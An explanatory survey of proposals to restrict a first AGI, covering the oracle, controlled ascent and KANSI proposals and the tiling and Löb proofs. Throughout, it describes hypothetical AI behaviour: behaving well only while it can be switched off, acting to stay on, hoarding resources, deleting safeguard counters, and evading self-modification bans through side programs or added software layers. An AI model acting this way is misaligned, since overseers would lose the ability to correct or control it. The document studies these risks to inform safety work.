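# Restricting a first AGI by withholding self-improvement or limiting it to answering questions

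## The two restrictions and the reasoning behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers worry that developers may build one before they know how to check what it is trying to do, and have proposed two ways to restrict the first such system. One is to keep it from improving itself until its developers are confident that its goals are safe. The other is to limit it to answering questions, which makes it an "oracle".

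### A machine its makers cannot correct

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many environments. An agent here is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. If two agents share a world and have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will usually prevail. By this definition, an agent can be intelligent without having good goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent system could devote itself to computing digits of pi and never conclude that the project was pointless.

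Such a system could do harm without being hostile. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) note in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that indifference to human survival could be enough, because a powerful system would have other uses for the resources people live on. "Friendliness" is the older term for an AI having goals that keep it from harming people, whether deliberately or by accident; most researchers now say "alignment".

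Friendliness is hard to specify and hard to verify. To show the difficulty of specifying it, Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, which might alter people's brains so that they want only what is easy to supply. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a trade-off that makes verification harder. Teaching a system to behave safely by rewarding good behaviour is much easier than writing out a goal that would produce the same behaviour, but the product of reward training is opaque, while a developer can check a written goal.

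Bostrom also concludes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that developers cannot rely on observing a system's behaviour, according to *Superintelligence 13*, part of Katja Grace's reading guide to the book. A capable system with bad goals would have good reason to behave well for as long as its developers could switch it off. Bostrom therefore argues, as an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains, that developers must have their controls in place before the system far outstrips them, because afterwards its advantage may be so large that nobody can correct it. Companies can release ordinary software and patch its faults later, but that approach assumes the software will not resist the patch.

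### The intelligence explosion

How quickly a system might move from correctable to uncorrectable depends largely on whether it can improve itself. The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition people often omit when they repeat the argument.

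Good also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He thought this would not be a lasting obstacle, because the machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself beyond recognition. The term self-improvement therefore has to cover both an AI that raises its own capability by changing its code, training or weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) and an AI that designs its successor. Self-modification is the narrower case in which a running system rewrites itself.

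Whether self-improvement becomes an "explosion" depends on how quickly each step gets harder. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor. If every machine works twice as fast as its designer, and each design is no harder than the last, the steps take a year, then six months, then three, and the whole series fits within two years. If each design is also twice as hard as the one before, every step takes a year and progress is steady. If difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows.

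Everitt and colleagues report several objections on this point from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, including that returns may diminish and that there may be physical limits on intelligence. Walsh also argued that speed alone does not amount to greater intelligence, since a dog will never beat a decent chess player however fast it thinks. In reply, Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person and so do more than a millennium of mental work in a day. This does little to answer the objection about diminishing returns, but it does suggest that human supervisors could lose control of a system without any explosion, because they could not keep up with it. Everitt and colleagues found little consensus on what would follow the creation of AGI, but the case for withholding self-improvement does not require one, because a developer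 who cannot rule out the two-year series has a reason to stop it at the first step.

### Why almost any goal favours self-improvement

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a developer who does not want a self-improving machine must do more than refrain from asking for one. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including self-improvement, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess, and he went through its reasoning in a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

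A robot whose only goal is to play chess can change its own software or hardware. Few other actions would serve that goal so well, because a more efficient algorithm would make it play better in every future game. It also has reason to protect the goal itself, because a future version that cared about something else would play less chess. It can't play chess while switched off, so it will act to stay on. Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly any project, and a goal that is only about chess gives the robot no reason to avoid taking them from other people. Philosophers call such aims instrumental goals because the system pursues them for the sake of something else, whatever that is.

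The claim that agents will protect their goals has exceptions. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with observing that an agent might deliberately give itself a desire for retribution, even to its own detriment, and let an opponent see the change so that its threats become credible. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that alters its goals so that it always honours contracts, which would make others more willing to deal with it. These exceptions don't weaken the claims about improvement and resources.

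*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, raises a more basic objection, that AI systems of the existing kind do not seek goals at all. In its account, people define a chess program's search space and search method, and the goal of winning belongs to them and not to the program. Omohundro could accept that the goal is theirs, because his argument needs only a system that picks whichever actions best serve some end, no matter whose end it is. The point about the search space is harder for him, because a program that searches only chess moves will never find the option of guarding its own plug. His reasoning therefore applies only to systems that can predict how their actions will affect the wider world, themselves included. He stated a condition of this kind in the talk, and an AGI would very probably meet it.

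### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

If the danger comes from a system acting on the world, another remedy is to stop it from acting. Armstrong distinguishes an oracle, which only answers questions, from a genie, which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and a sovereign, which acts on its own goals. An oracle asked about malaria would describe a vaccine. A genie ordered to end the disease would make and distribute the vaccine, then wait for its next command. A sovereign would work to improve public health, or whatever else its goals favoured, without being ordered to. Genies and sovereigns are both agents.

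An oracle is attractive because people can agree on what a good one would do. Armstrong points out that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a sovereign with their own values built in, but they would all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays where it is and answers accurately. He infers that a safe oracle is far easier to specify than a safe agent.

Some disagree with him. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an article in the reference wiki of a forum on AI and rationality, summarises an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on Friendliness. He argues that to answer correctly, a system must select true beliefs from a vast number of false ones, and that selecting them is already pursuing a goal. More computing power would help it pursue that goal, so an oracle could have the same reasons as the chess robot to gather resources. The article also gives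 a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser in which an oracle with its own goals would be safe only if those goals fully matched human ones. On that view, specifying a safe oracle is as hard as Friendliness. The disagreement is about whether "answer accurately and do nothing else" can fully describe a powerful system's goal, or whether it leaves the system free to choose harmful means of being accurate.

### Two independent restrictions

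Limiting a system to answering questions and barring it from improving itself are independent restrictions. A system can have either, both or neither, which makes four kinds of system.

| | May not improve itself | May improve itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Oracle** | A pocket calculator, which answers questions in arithmetic and never changes | A question-answering AGI that rewrites its own reasoning code so that its answers become more accurate |
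| **Agent** | A self-driving car that runs only the software its maker installs | Omohundro's chess robot, which rewrites its program and gathers computers in order to win more games |

The examples on the left are ordinary machines with narrow abilities. According to Grace's guide in *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom counts calculators as limited oracles. An AGI could occupy the same cells if it had general abilities but its design were fixed or it could only answer questions.

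In practice the columns are less separate than they look in the table. Developers might ask an oracle how to build a better AI and then build it. That would complete one round of Good's loop, with people doing the manual part, even though the oracle had only answered questions. Everitt and colleagues report a related suggestion by the researcher Eric Drexler that an AI industry which automates more and more of its own research could reach superhuman ability without any goal-driven agent. Drexler considered this path safer because it avoids agents with long-term plans. But it also gives developers who want to prevent an intelligence explosion a reason to monitor how the laboratory uses AI in its research as closely as they monitor the AI itself.

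### Capability, motivation and time

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) describes Bostrom's two families of methods for controlling an AI. Capability control limits what a system can do, know or output, so that it cannot threaten people whatever its motives. One example is boxing, which confines an AI to a sealed computer with restricted inputs and outputs. Motivational control, which Bostrom calls motivation selection, shapes what the system is trying to do, with the aim of Friendliness.

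In their simplest forms, both restrictions are capability controls. The developer denies the system access to its own code, or allows it to affect the world only through text. In the motivational form of either restriction, the developer tries to build a system that has no inclination to change itself or to do anything beyond answering. Motivational versions promise more, but they require the ability to shape an AI's motives, and developers need restrictions because they lack that ability. Armstrong remarks that anyone who had completely solved the problem of an oracle's motives would already have a friendly AI.

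For this reason most advocates offer the restrictions as temporary measures. Sotala and Yampolskiy rank confinement and oracles among the promising approaches for the medium term, but for the long term they look to other methods, such as systems that learn what people value. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom work out the oracle proposal in detail in a 2012 paper. A temporary restriction is meant to give researchers time to work on Friendliness, which raises three questions: does it prevent the harm, can developers enforce it on the system, and will they keep it in place while others advance?

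A restriction can work as intended and still leave the harm possible. An AGI that never improves itself may still run much faster than a person. Its owners can train it in a skill once and then copy it as often as they like, and Armstrong imagines them linking the copies into committees that no human group could out-think. An oracle affects the world through the people who read its answers, and they may believe a misleading answer or come to depend on the oracle too much to turn it off.

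Omohundro called the effort to prevent self-improvement hopeless and advised designers to work on the system's goals instead. He argued that if changing itself would serve a system's goal, the system will treat any barrier around its code as a problem to solve. He expected an implanted aversion to self-change to fail too, because the system could build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software above its original code and make the changes there. His conclusion assumes that the system is clever enough to find these workarounds and has a goal that rewards them. Advocates of restricting the first AGI ask only that the restriction hold for a while, which it might if the system did not meet both conditions.

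Even if developers can enforce a restriction, they forgo some of the AGI's benefits for as long as they keep it. Everitt and colleagues cite the worry of Bostrom and the essayist Gwern that people will not resist turning a safe, specialised tool into an agent, because it can do more for them the more they hand over to it, and that competition between organisations (which later authors have modelled as a race) will make restraint harder still. Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, although he admitted that the figure could turn out to be negative. He also opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so a developer who agrees with him will see delay itself as a danger.

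## Proposals to withhold self-improvement from a first system

A developer could withhold self-improvement temporarily or build a system that is never meant to improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a version of each. He proposed the temporary version, "controlled ascent", in 2001, when the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) intended to build an AI that would improve itself far beyond human level. His version of the second is the "known-algorithm non-self-improving" agent, or KANSI.

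### Controlled ascent

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposes asking a system to hold off on a "hard takeoff", a sudden and very fast run of self-improvement, if it becomes capable of one before its programmers have made enough progress on Friendliness. A hard takeoff becomes possible when a system has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code, and neither condition depends on that progress. If AI takes a long time to develop, computers will be faster when it arrives, so a takeoff could start while the system is still fairly unintelligent.

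A counter triggers the delay. Yudkowsky imagined a primitive self-improving program like Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had improved itself to a limited degree. The counter goes up by one whenever the program creates or improves a rule of thumb, successfully adjusts a setting or makes a discovery. This happens about 1,000 times on an ordinary day. When the programmers have looked at the system and are satisfied, they press a button that validates the changes so far.

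If 10,000 improvements build up without validation, the program sends the programmers an early alert. At 50,000, it stops trying to improve but keeps running. It may still learn a little automatically, so Yudkowsky allowed another 1,000 improvements before it saves its state and shuts down. At the normal rate, about 14,000 improvements would build up over a two-week holiday, enough to trigger the alert but not the pause. A hard takeoff might add 50,000 in far less than an hour, so the program checks the count after every improvement.

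The programmers end the pause by inspecting the system and validating what it has done. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because the counter measures only how much has changed since the last inspection, and a programmer can end the pause without understanding the changes. Yudkowsky noted that the counter would also miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very large improvements, and would act too late if a program reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He still wanted it in every self-improving program because it was easy to write. Lenat's Eurisko had no safeguard when he switched it on, except that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible.

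### Why the system must already be willing

A counter in the code that switches off self-improvement works only on a system too simple to notice it. A more capable system might find its self-improvement switched off and treat this as a fault to repair, or it might mistake the counter for a bug and delete it. Yudkowsky concluded that beyond a certain level of ability, a safeguard has to make sense in terms of the system's own goals.

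Yudkowsky therefore proposed to make the pause one of the system's goals. The system ordinarily values self-improvement because it expects a more capable version of itself to be more Friendly. In his example, another improvement is initially worth +1,000. After 50,000 unchecked improvements, the value of another drops to −100, because improvement without outside guidance could make the system less Friendly. After 51,000, it drops to −10,000, and the system goes into stasis until the programmers arrive. The improvements it has already made keep their value, so it has no reason to undo them. For systems of moderate ability, he added an ordinary shutdown at 51,050 in case the goals failed.

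This arrangement depends on the system accepting that it may be wrong and treating its programmers' judgement as evidence about what it should do. A system with bad goals would have no reason to do either. Yudkowsky also worried that the proposal would be redundant, since a system that could work out for itself why it should pause would probably be Friendly enough to go through a takeoff without pausing. But he decided that a system needs less understanding to accept a request to pause than to work out the reasons for itself. If he was right, controlled ascent could help developers who have got part of the way to Friendliness, but it offers very little to those who have gone wrong without realising it.

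Even that partial success may be hard to achieve. In a later discussion of *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post Sotala co-wrote, Yudkowsky said that making such a tripwire survive self-modification would mean solving "a hard open problem". The system would have to calculate that being suspended and examined was better than whatever it was about to do. He regarded tripwires as fallbacks that might reveal a bad design in time for its developers to abandon it, and he thought it would be suicidal to patch the problem and carry on.

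The pause cannot last indefinitely either. Yudkowsky doubted that any sensible set of goals could justify a permanent delay, and he thought an AI might see a series of temporary delays as evidence only that its programmers had lost their nerve. The programmers' input also loses its value once the AI can predict everything they would tell it. Outside pressure might end the pause even sooner. Yudkowsky feared a public panic, and wanted any project in a hard takeoff to consult the Singularity Institute's specialist and tell nobody else. He admitted that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout.

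Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, and Joel Pitt urged a related approach, according to Sotala's post. If takeoff is gradual, developers can run safety tests on early AGIs and perhaps have them work on the safety problem. This works only if early self-improvement is slow and people supervise it closely. Controlled ascent is meant to create those conditions in a system that could improve itself faster.

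An AI might also choose not to improve itself, even if no one restricted it. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable system, which might not share its goals. Omohundro's chess robot both protects its goal and improves itself, but in Salib's account the first tendency may restrain the second. This caution would serve the AI's own goals, whatever they were, so it would end once the AI learned how to make a successor that shared them. That could happen before people had any assurance about the goals the successor would inherit.

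### Known algorithms and no self-improvement

Yudkowsky set out the longer-lasting restriction in *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* (KANSI), a page on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment. In this scenario, the first AI powerful enough to decide what happens next consists of algorithms that people understand, and it does not modify itself extensively. Its advantage comes from something else, such as an enormous number of computers. Yudkowsky's example is a system that runs algorithms similar to deep learning on Google's or Amazon's machines. It can work out how proteins fold and can build nanotechnology, while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve.

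Several problems become easier if such a system does not modify itself. Its developers don't have to ensure that its goals and safeguards would survive self-modification, a property called reflective stability. If they have found the part of the system that represents people, or the part that represents its own off switch, they can expect that part to stay where it is. They can also leave out a dangerous ability with less fear that the system will add it later.

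Withholding self-improvement gives up whatever capability it would have provided, and nobody knows how much that is. If self-improvement gives little benefit until a system is very advanced, a well-funded team could reach AGI first without it. If the benefit is large and comes early, a much smaller team that uses self-improvement may get there first. Yudkowsky gave this uncertainty as one reason MIRI did not limit its research to KANSI designs.

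Developers also cannot get a KANSI system just by deciding not to build self-improvement into it. People cannot edit their own brains, but they built calculators to do arithmetic differently from the way their brains do it. Similarly, an AGI with frozen code that was slow at planning deliveries might write a separate scheduling program and consult it from then on. Its own code would be unchanged, but part of its thinking would now happen in a program its developers were not watching.

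This is one of the workarounds that Omohundro predicted. Yudkowsky thought the risk would grow with the gap between how a system thinks and how it would prefer to think. Constant supervision might catch most workarounds but miss a few. He suggested that a KANSI system might also need "corrigibility", a disposition to accept correction instead of working around it, and that developers would still need to study reflective stability to keep the gap small. KANSI therefore reduces the alignment research that developers must do first, but doesn't eliminate it.

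### Whether self-modification is a special danger

The page has a long exchange of comments about whether the restriction targets the right thing. Archived copies omit the commenters' names, but the objector is probably Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote about a closely related subject in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, a post on his *AI control blog*. The defender is probably Yudkowsky, although he refers to "Eliezer" in the third person.

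The objector saw no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and AI systems that design other AI systems. Researchers already use powerful software to develop AI, and he expected that software to improve until human involvement no longer helped. If developers can align a KANSI system, he did not see why the problem would be different in kind once AI starts doing the design work. A KANSI system might build other AIs against its developers' wishes, but that would mean they had already failed to align it. He thought the distinction could matter only if takeoff were so fast that a rival system, created by accident inside a project, could overpower the project despite its lead.

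He then tried to put the worry in his own terms, suggesting that AI systems might become extremely good at designing more capable AI but remain much worse at helping people control it. The defender agreed that this was the kind of scenario he had in mind. In his view, Eurisko had achieved some self-improvement but left every question of control to Lenat, and natural selection's creation of human beings was similar. He thought it extremely probable that AI systems creating new algorithms would help "not at all" with alignment unless they were already fully Friendly.

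The objector conceded that researchers can test whether a design is more capable, but may need human judgement to tell whether it is aligned. That judgement could become a bottleneck when the AI works very fast, and could fail when the AI's work is too advanced for people to assess. He accepted that people might therefore keep a comparative advantage in alignment research, but not that AI would be useless at it. He argued that if alignment is simply the harder problem, AI that helps with both alignment and capabilities makes "the game go faster" without changing it.

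The case for keeping AI out of AI design depends partly on whether AI speeds up alignment research as much as capability research. Suppose that, without help from AI, a laboratory needs four years to build a dangerously capable system and three years to learn how to align one. If AI speeds up both kinds of research fourfold, the dangerous system takes one year and the alignment work takes nine months, so the laboratory still learns how to align the system before building it. If AI speeds up only the capability research, the dangerous system arrives two years before the laboratory knows how to align it. The laboratory would then have good reason to keep AI out of AI design, whether or not any system was modifying itself.

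The defender's examples do little to show which case is more likely. Lenat could not ask Eurisko for ideas about controlling it, and natural selection involved no attempt at alignment. Systems that can read and write research papers might be more useful. AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does, but these measurements are relevant to the dispute only if they separate alignment work from other research.

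The two also disagreed about whether anyone would be in a position to use KANSI. The defender imagined a large organisation, perhaps with a modest lead in algorithms, that could give up self-improvement without falling behind a medium-sized competitor that allowed it. The objector saw this as another plan to build inefficient AI and then coordinate to keep more efficient versions out. He thought such a plan would need political progress or a sudden seizure of power to work, and that it seemed "clearly doomed" unless the world became convinced that the situation was extraordinarily dire.

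### Whether today's neural networks qualify

A neural network becomes more capable as training changes its weights. The defender acknowledged in the exchange that a network undergoing gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, could be described as "improving itself", but argued that the procedure does not change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. By that standard, today's networks count as systems without self-improvement. Engineers know the training algorithm and the network's architecture, and a model released with fixed weights does not rewrite itself in use.

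But the defender also expected a KANSI system's representations to be "reasonably transparent and known", so that people could monitor its thoughts. A known training procedure does not guarantee this, because an engineer can describe every step of a network's training and still be unable to say what the resulting weights represent. Another commenter asked about a system that gradually replaces its initial features with better ones it finds in the data. He didn't think this was self-modification in the classic sense, but neural networks do something similar during training, and replacing the features removes the familiar concepts that the developers hoped to monitor.

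Today's networks therefore satisfy the wording of KANSI better than its purpose. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggests that developers who cannot read a component's internal representations can partly compensate by controlling its computing power, what it can communicate with and whether it can change. These controls would help to keep a network from improving itself, but would help less in working out whether it was safe to let it start.

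### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler's case for automated research is a more serious problem for a ban on self-modification, because he considers automation the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and it lets the research process improve itself even if each system within it stays fixed. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, devising benchmarks, searching for better architectures and designing chips. None requires a system that can do everything. As AI takes over more tasks, each advance speeds up the next, and if every task can eventually be automated, there is no obvious limit to the pace.

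Drexler gives self-driving cars as an example of systems that can be improved without improving themselves. A car does not have to rewrite its own software as it drives. The manufacturer can collect data from millions of miles of driving a day, use them to develop a better version centrally, test it and send it to every car. Drexler expects developers to prefer this arrangement because it pools the experience of all the copies and allows testing before release. He thinks that putting the whole research process into one autonomous agent would be harder and bring no compensating advantage.

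*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, a draft by Alexey Turchin (2018), describes ways an AI could improve that a ban on self-modification could miss. He distinguishes improvements in hardware, learning, code and goals, and argues that small gains at several levels could add up to a mild form of superintelligence even if the improvements did not help produce further ones. A broader ban on self-improvement that also forbade an AI to design its successor would block more of these, but not all of them.

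| Route to greater capability | Does a ban on self-modification stop it? | Does a ban on self-improvement stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A running system rewrites its own code | Yes | Yes |
| A system writes a separate program and relies on it | No | Unclear, because the system itself has not changed |
| Several AI services design a better AI, which people install | No | Only if the ban treats the services as one system designing its successor |
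| People run the same system on more computers | No | No |

KANSI does somewhat better than a simple ban because it also requires algorithms that people understand. If automated research produced a design that nobody understood, the resulting system would not qualify as KANSI, even if people had installed it. The requirement would still allow a long series of designs that people did understand, and these might be enough for very rapid progress. A developer who limited researchers' use of AI to slow that progress would have to decide when an ordinary programming tool counts as helping to design the next system.

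Drexler does not recommend such a limit. He argues that basic research can be fast and safe with relatively little human guidance, as long as people closely guide the development of the applications they release. He acknowledges that the same research services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that automation may bring the more familiar harms of AI sooner than people expect. His argument gives reason to think that self-modifying agents are unnecessary. As an answer to the question in the KANSI exchange of whether alignment research would keep up with everything else, it depends on his expectation that AI services will be good at modelling what people approve of and at checking one another's work.

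### Rivals who do not wait

A team that waits until it is confident of its system's goals has to solve Friendliness while its rivals keep working on AGI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised this objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's (2008) essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg understood Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. He expected the solution to take longer than the first powerful AGI, so he thought a team following this plan was unlikely to be first. It would be one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and its work would probably not affect the future at all. He also thought that people who studied Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things.

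Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner, and that beating rivals matters only to a team that can offer something better. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness is not a separate module, and that research on it is AGI research with the unstable designs ruled out. Neither reply shows that the careful team would win. Nesov may be right that rushing is useless even if Legg is right that waiting means losing. A reader called Kingreaper later suggested that two teams might combine their work if one finished a theory of Friendliness as the other finished an AGI. This would let the slower team affect the outcome, but only if the faster team was willing to listen and its design could accommodate the theory.

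Withholding self-improvement would let a team build its AGI early and then study Friendliness using a real design, which answers Legg's complaint about theorising in the abstract first. It only postpones the problem of speed, because a rival that allows self-improvement may still overtake the team while it studies.

Sotala's post raises the same concern but argues that imperfect safeguards are worth having in the system that wins the race, because the team behind it will probably have no Friendliness requirement. Sotala prefers a 40% chance of 40% safety to a 10% chance of complete safety. Multiplying each pair of figures gives 16% and 10%.

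Yudkowsky rejected the 40% figure. He replied that if every self-modification carries an independent chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chances accumulate until corruption is practically certain. With a probability *p* of corruption at each change, the goals survive *n* changes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, the chance that the goals have been corrupted is about 5% after 50,000 changes, the threshold he had chosen for controlled ascent, and about 63% after a million. After a billion changes, the number he used in his reply, the goals have almost no chance of surviving.

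Withholding self-modification keeps *n*, the number of self-modifications, at zero. Controlled ascent keeps it fairly small between inspections, which helps only if the programmers can spot a corrupted change and reverse it. Once developers lift either restriction, a low risk per change is no longer enough, because a system may keep changing itself indefinitely. Yudkowsky hoped that computer chips behave predictably enough for precise methods, such as proofs about a successor, to prevent the independent failures altogether.

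## What a team would have to know before allowing self-modification

A team that temporarily withholds self-improvement has to decide when it is confident enough to allow it. It needs to know that the system has good goals today and that those goals will survive a long series of rewrites. Most formal research addresses only whether goals survive, which is not enough because an agent that preserves its goals perfectly will also preserve bad ones.

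Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion self-modifications. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he said it should cover the criterion by which the AI chooses its actions, not their effects on the world. Without this guarantee, he expected the AI's values to drift until it became clever enough to guarantee its own later changes, and whatever values it had by then would be permanent. He also wrote that testing could not guarantee that programmers had given an AI the values they intended.

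### A machine that waits for a proof

The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, requires the strictest standard of evidence for every change. The machine may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*).

The machine's software starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be an ordinary learning program that performs quite badly. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the cost of computation and whatever its designers know about its environment. The axioms also include a utility function, a formula for how well the machine is doing. In Schmidhuber's standard example, utility is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

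*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the current reward, *T* is the end of the machine's lifetime, and E is the expected value. The searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that making one now would give higher utility than leaving the software unchanged. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

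If the machine leaves its software alone, it keeps searching for rewrites. A proof that a rewrite is better than the status quo therefore also shows that it is better than waiting for whatever the search would find later. Schmidhuber calls these rewrites "globally optimal", provided that the axioms are consistent. The machine does not have to calculate the exact utility of rewriting or of waiting, only prove which is higher. It might easily prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time it takes to install the change.

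The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove beneficial, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. This makes it cautious about change but not necessarily safe. The proof shows only that a rewrite serves the utility function. If the designers left something important out of that function, the machine could make a rewrite that provably increases its reward but harms people. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year life proves that it should spend ten years using physical resources from its environment to build itself faster hardware. Omohundro's chess robot would also have reason to build itself faster hardware.

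A Gödel machine can even replace its utility function, but only with one that is provably better according to the old one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless to an agent's original goal, whatever that goal is, if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its changes and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that judged a change by the goal it would have afterwards could give itself a goal that was easy to satisfy.

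The requirement of proof may not last either. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the machine earns the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible, so it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A team that wanted every future change to come with a proof would have to make that requirement part of the machine's goal.

### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own proofs

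Schmidhuber's theorem describes what happens after the machine finds a proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a reason why an agent may be unable to find one when the new version will make its own decisions. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, and called this "tiling" because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

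Suppose an agent takes an action only if its proof system, *T*, proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that would follow the same rule and use the same system. It cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, because a more capable successor will think of things that its builder has not. It has to reason more generally:

1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
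2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is the obstacle, because the agent reasons in *T* and would need *T* to prove that *T*'s own proofs are reliable. For any statement *P*, it would have to prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that *T* can prove this only when it can already prove *P*. If *T* could prove this for every *P*, it could prove every *P*, including 0 = 1.

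The theorem follows from Gödel's discovery that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Adding the assumption that *P* is false to *T* gives a larger system. This larger system can prove that *T* does not prove *P*, since otherwise *P* would be true. It can also prove that if *T* does not prove *P*, adding the assumption that *P* is false cannot create a contradiction. The larger system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since *T* contradicts the assumption that *P* is false, *T* must prove *P*.

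The agent can therefore trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if the agent can prove the same thing directly. It could build a machine to carry out actions it had already checked, but it could not use this argument to approve a successor that makes new decisions, even an exact copy of itself. This limit is much more serious than occasionally rejecting a safe change for lack of a proof. A Gödel machine might avoid the problem when it can show that a rewrite will do exactly the same things faster, but many useful rewrites would change what it does.

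### Ways around the obstacle

One remedy is to give the builder a stronger proof system than its successor. If the builder uses *T* plus an axiom stating that everything *T* proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses *T* alone. But that successor cannot trust another agent that uses *T*, so it has to build one with a weaker system. A team could prepare for a thousand generations by starting with a thousand extra axioms, each stating that everything the system below it proves is true. The series would still end, and each generation could prove less than the one before.

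In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor proposes that the agent prove only that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. He reports that this gives a basic form of tiling. A person who already trusts the proof system can infer "this is safe" from "there will be a proof that this is safe", but Löb's theorem prevents the agent from doing so in general.

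Another approach is to give up certainty. Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he did not show that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) offers some positive results. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

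The simplest result from Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that chooses a policy in advance, covering every situation it might face. They prove that if the world responds only to what the agent visibly does, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. For example, suppose a robot could use a soldering iron to rewire itself so that it always turns left. Rewiring gains it nothing, because it could instead pretend to use the iron and then choose to turn left every time.

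They find this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent can work out all its decisions at once. Their next result covers an agent that decides as each situation arises, but the result depends on the assumption that the agent's separate decisions fit together well, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that such theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice.

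The results also don't cover the usual reason for self-improvement, which is to think faster or better. The agent in the simplest result can already find the best policy, however much computation that takes, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself for this purpose. A real AGI would have limited computing power, which would give it good reason to do so. A team could use these theorems to look for designs that give an AGI no incentive to discard its safeguards, but it could not yet use them to approve a particular rewrite.

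### Whether people can check a program for harm

A team might try to avoid the problem of self-trust by checking each new version from outside. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, journal version 2021) that no checking procedure can work for every program.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker. For any program and input, they could write a second program that runs the first on that input in isolation, then does something harmful if the first one stops. The second program would cause harm exactly when the first one stopped, so checking it for harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

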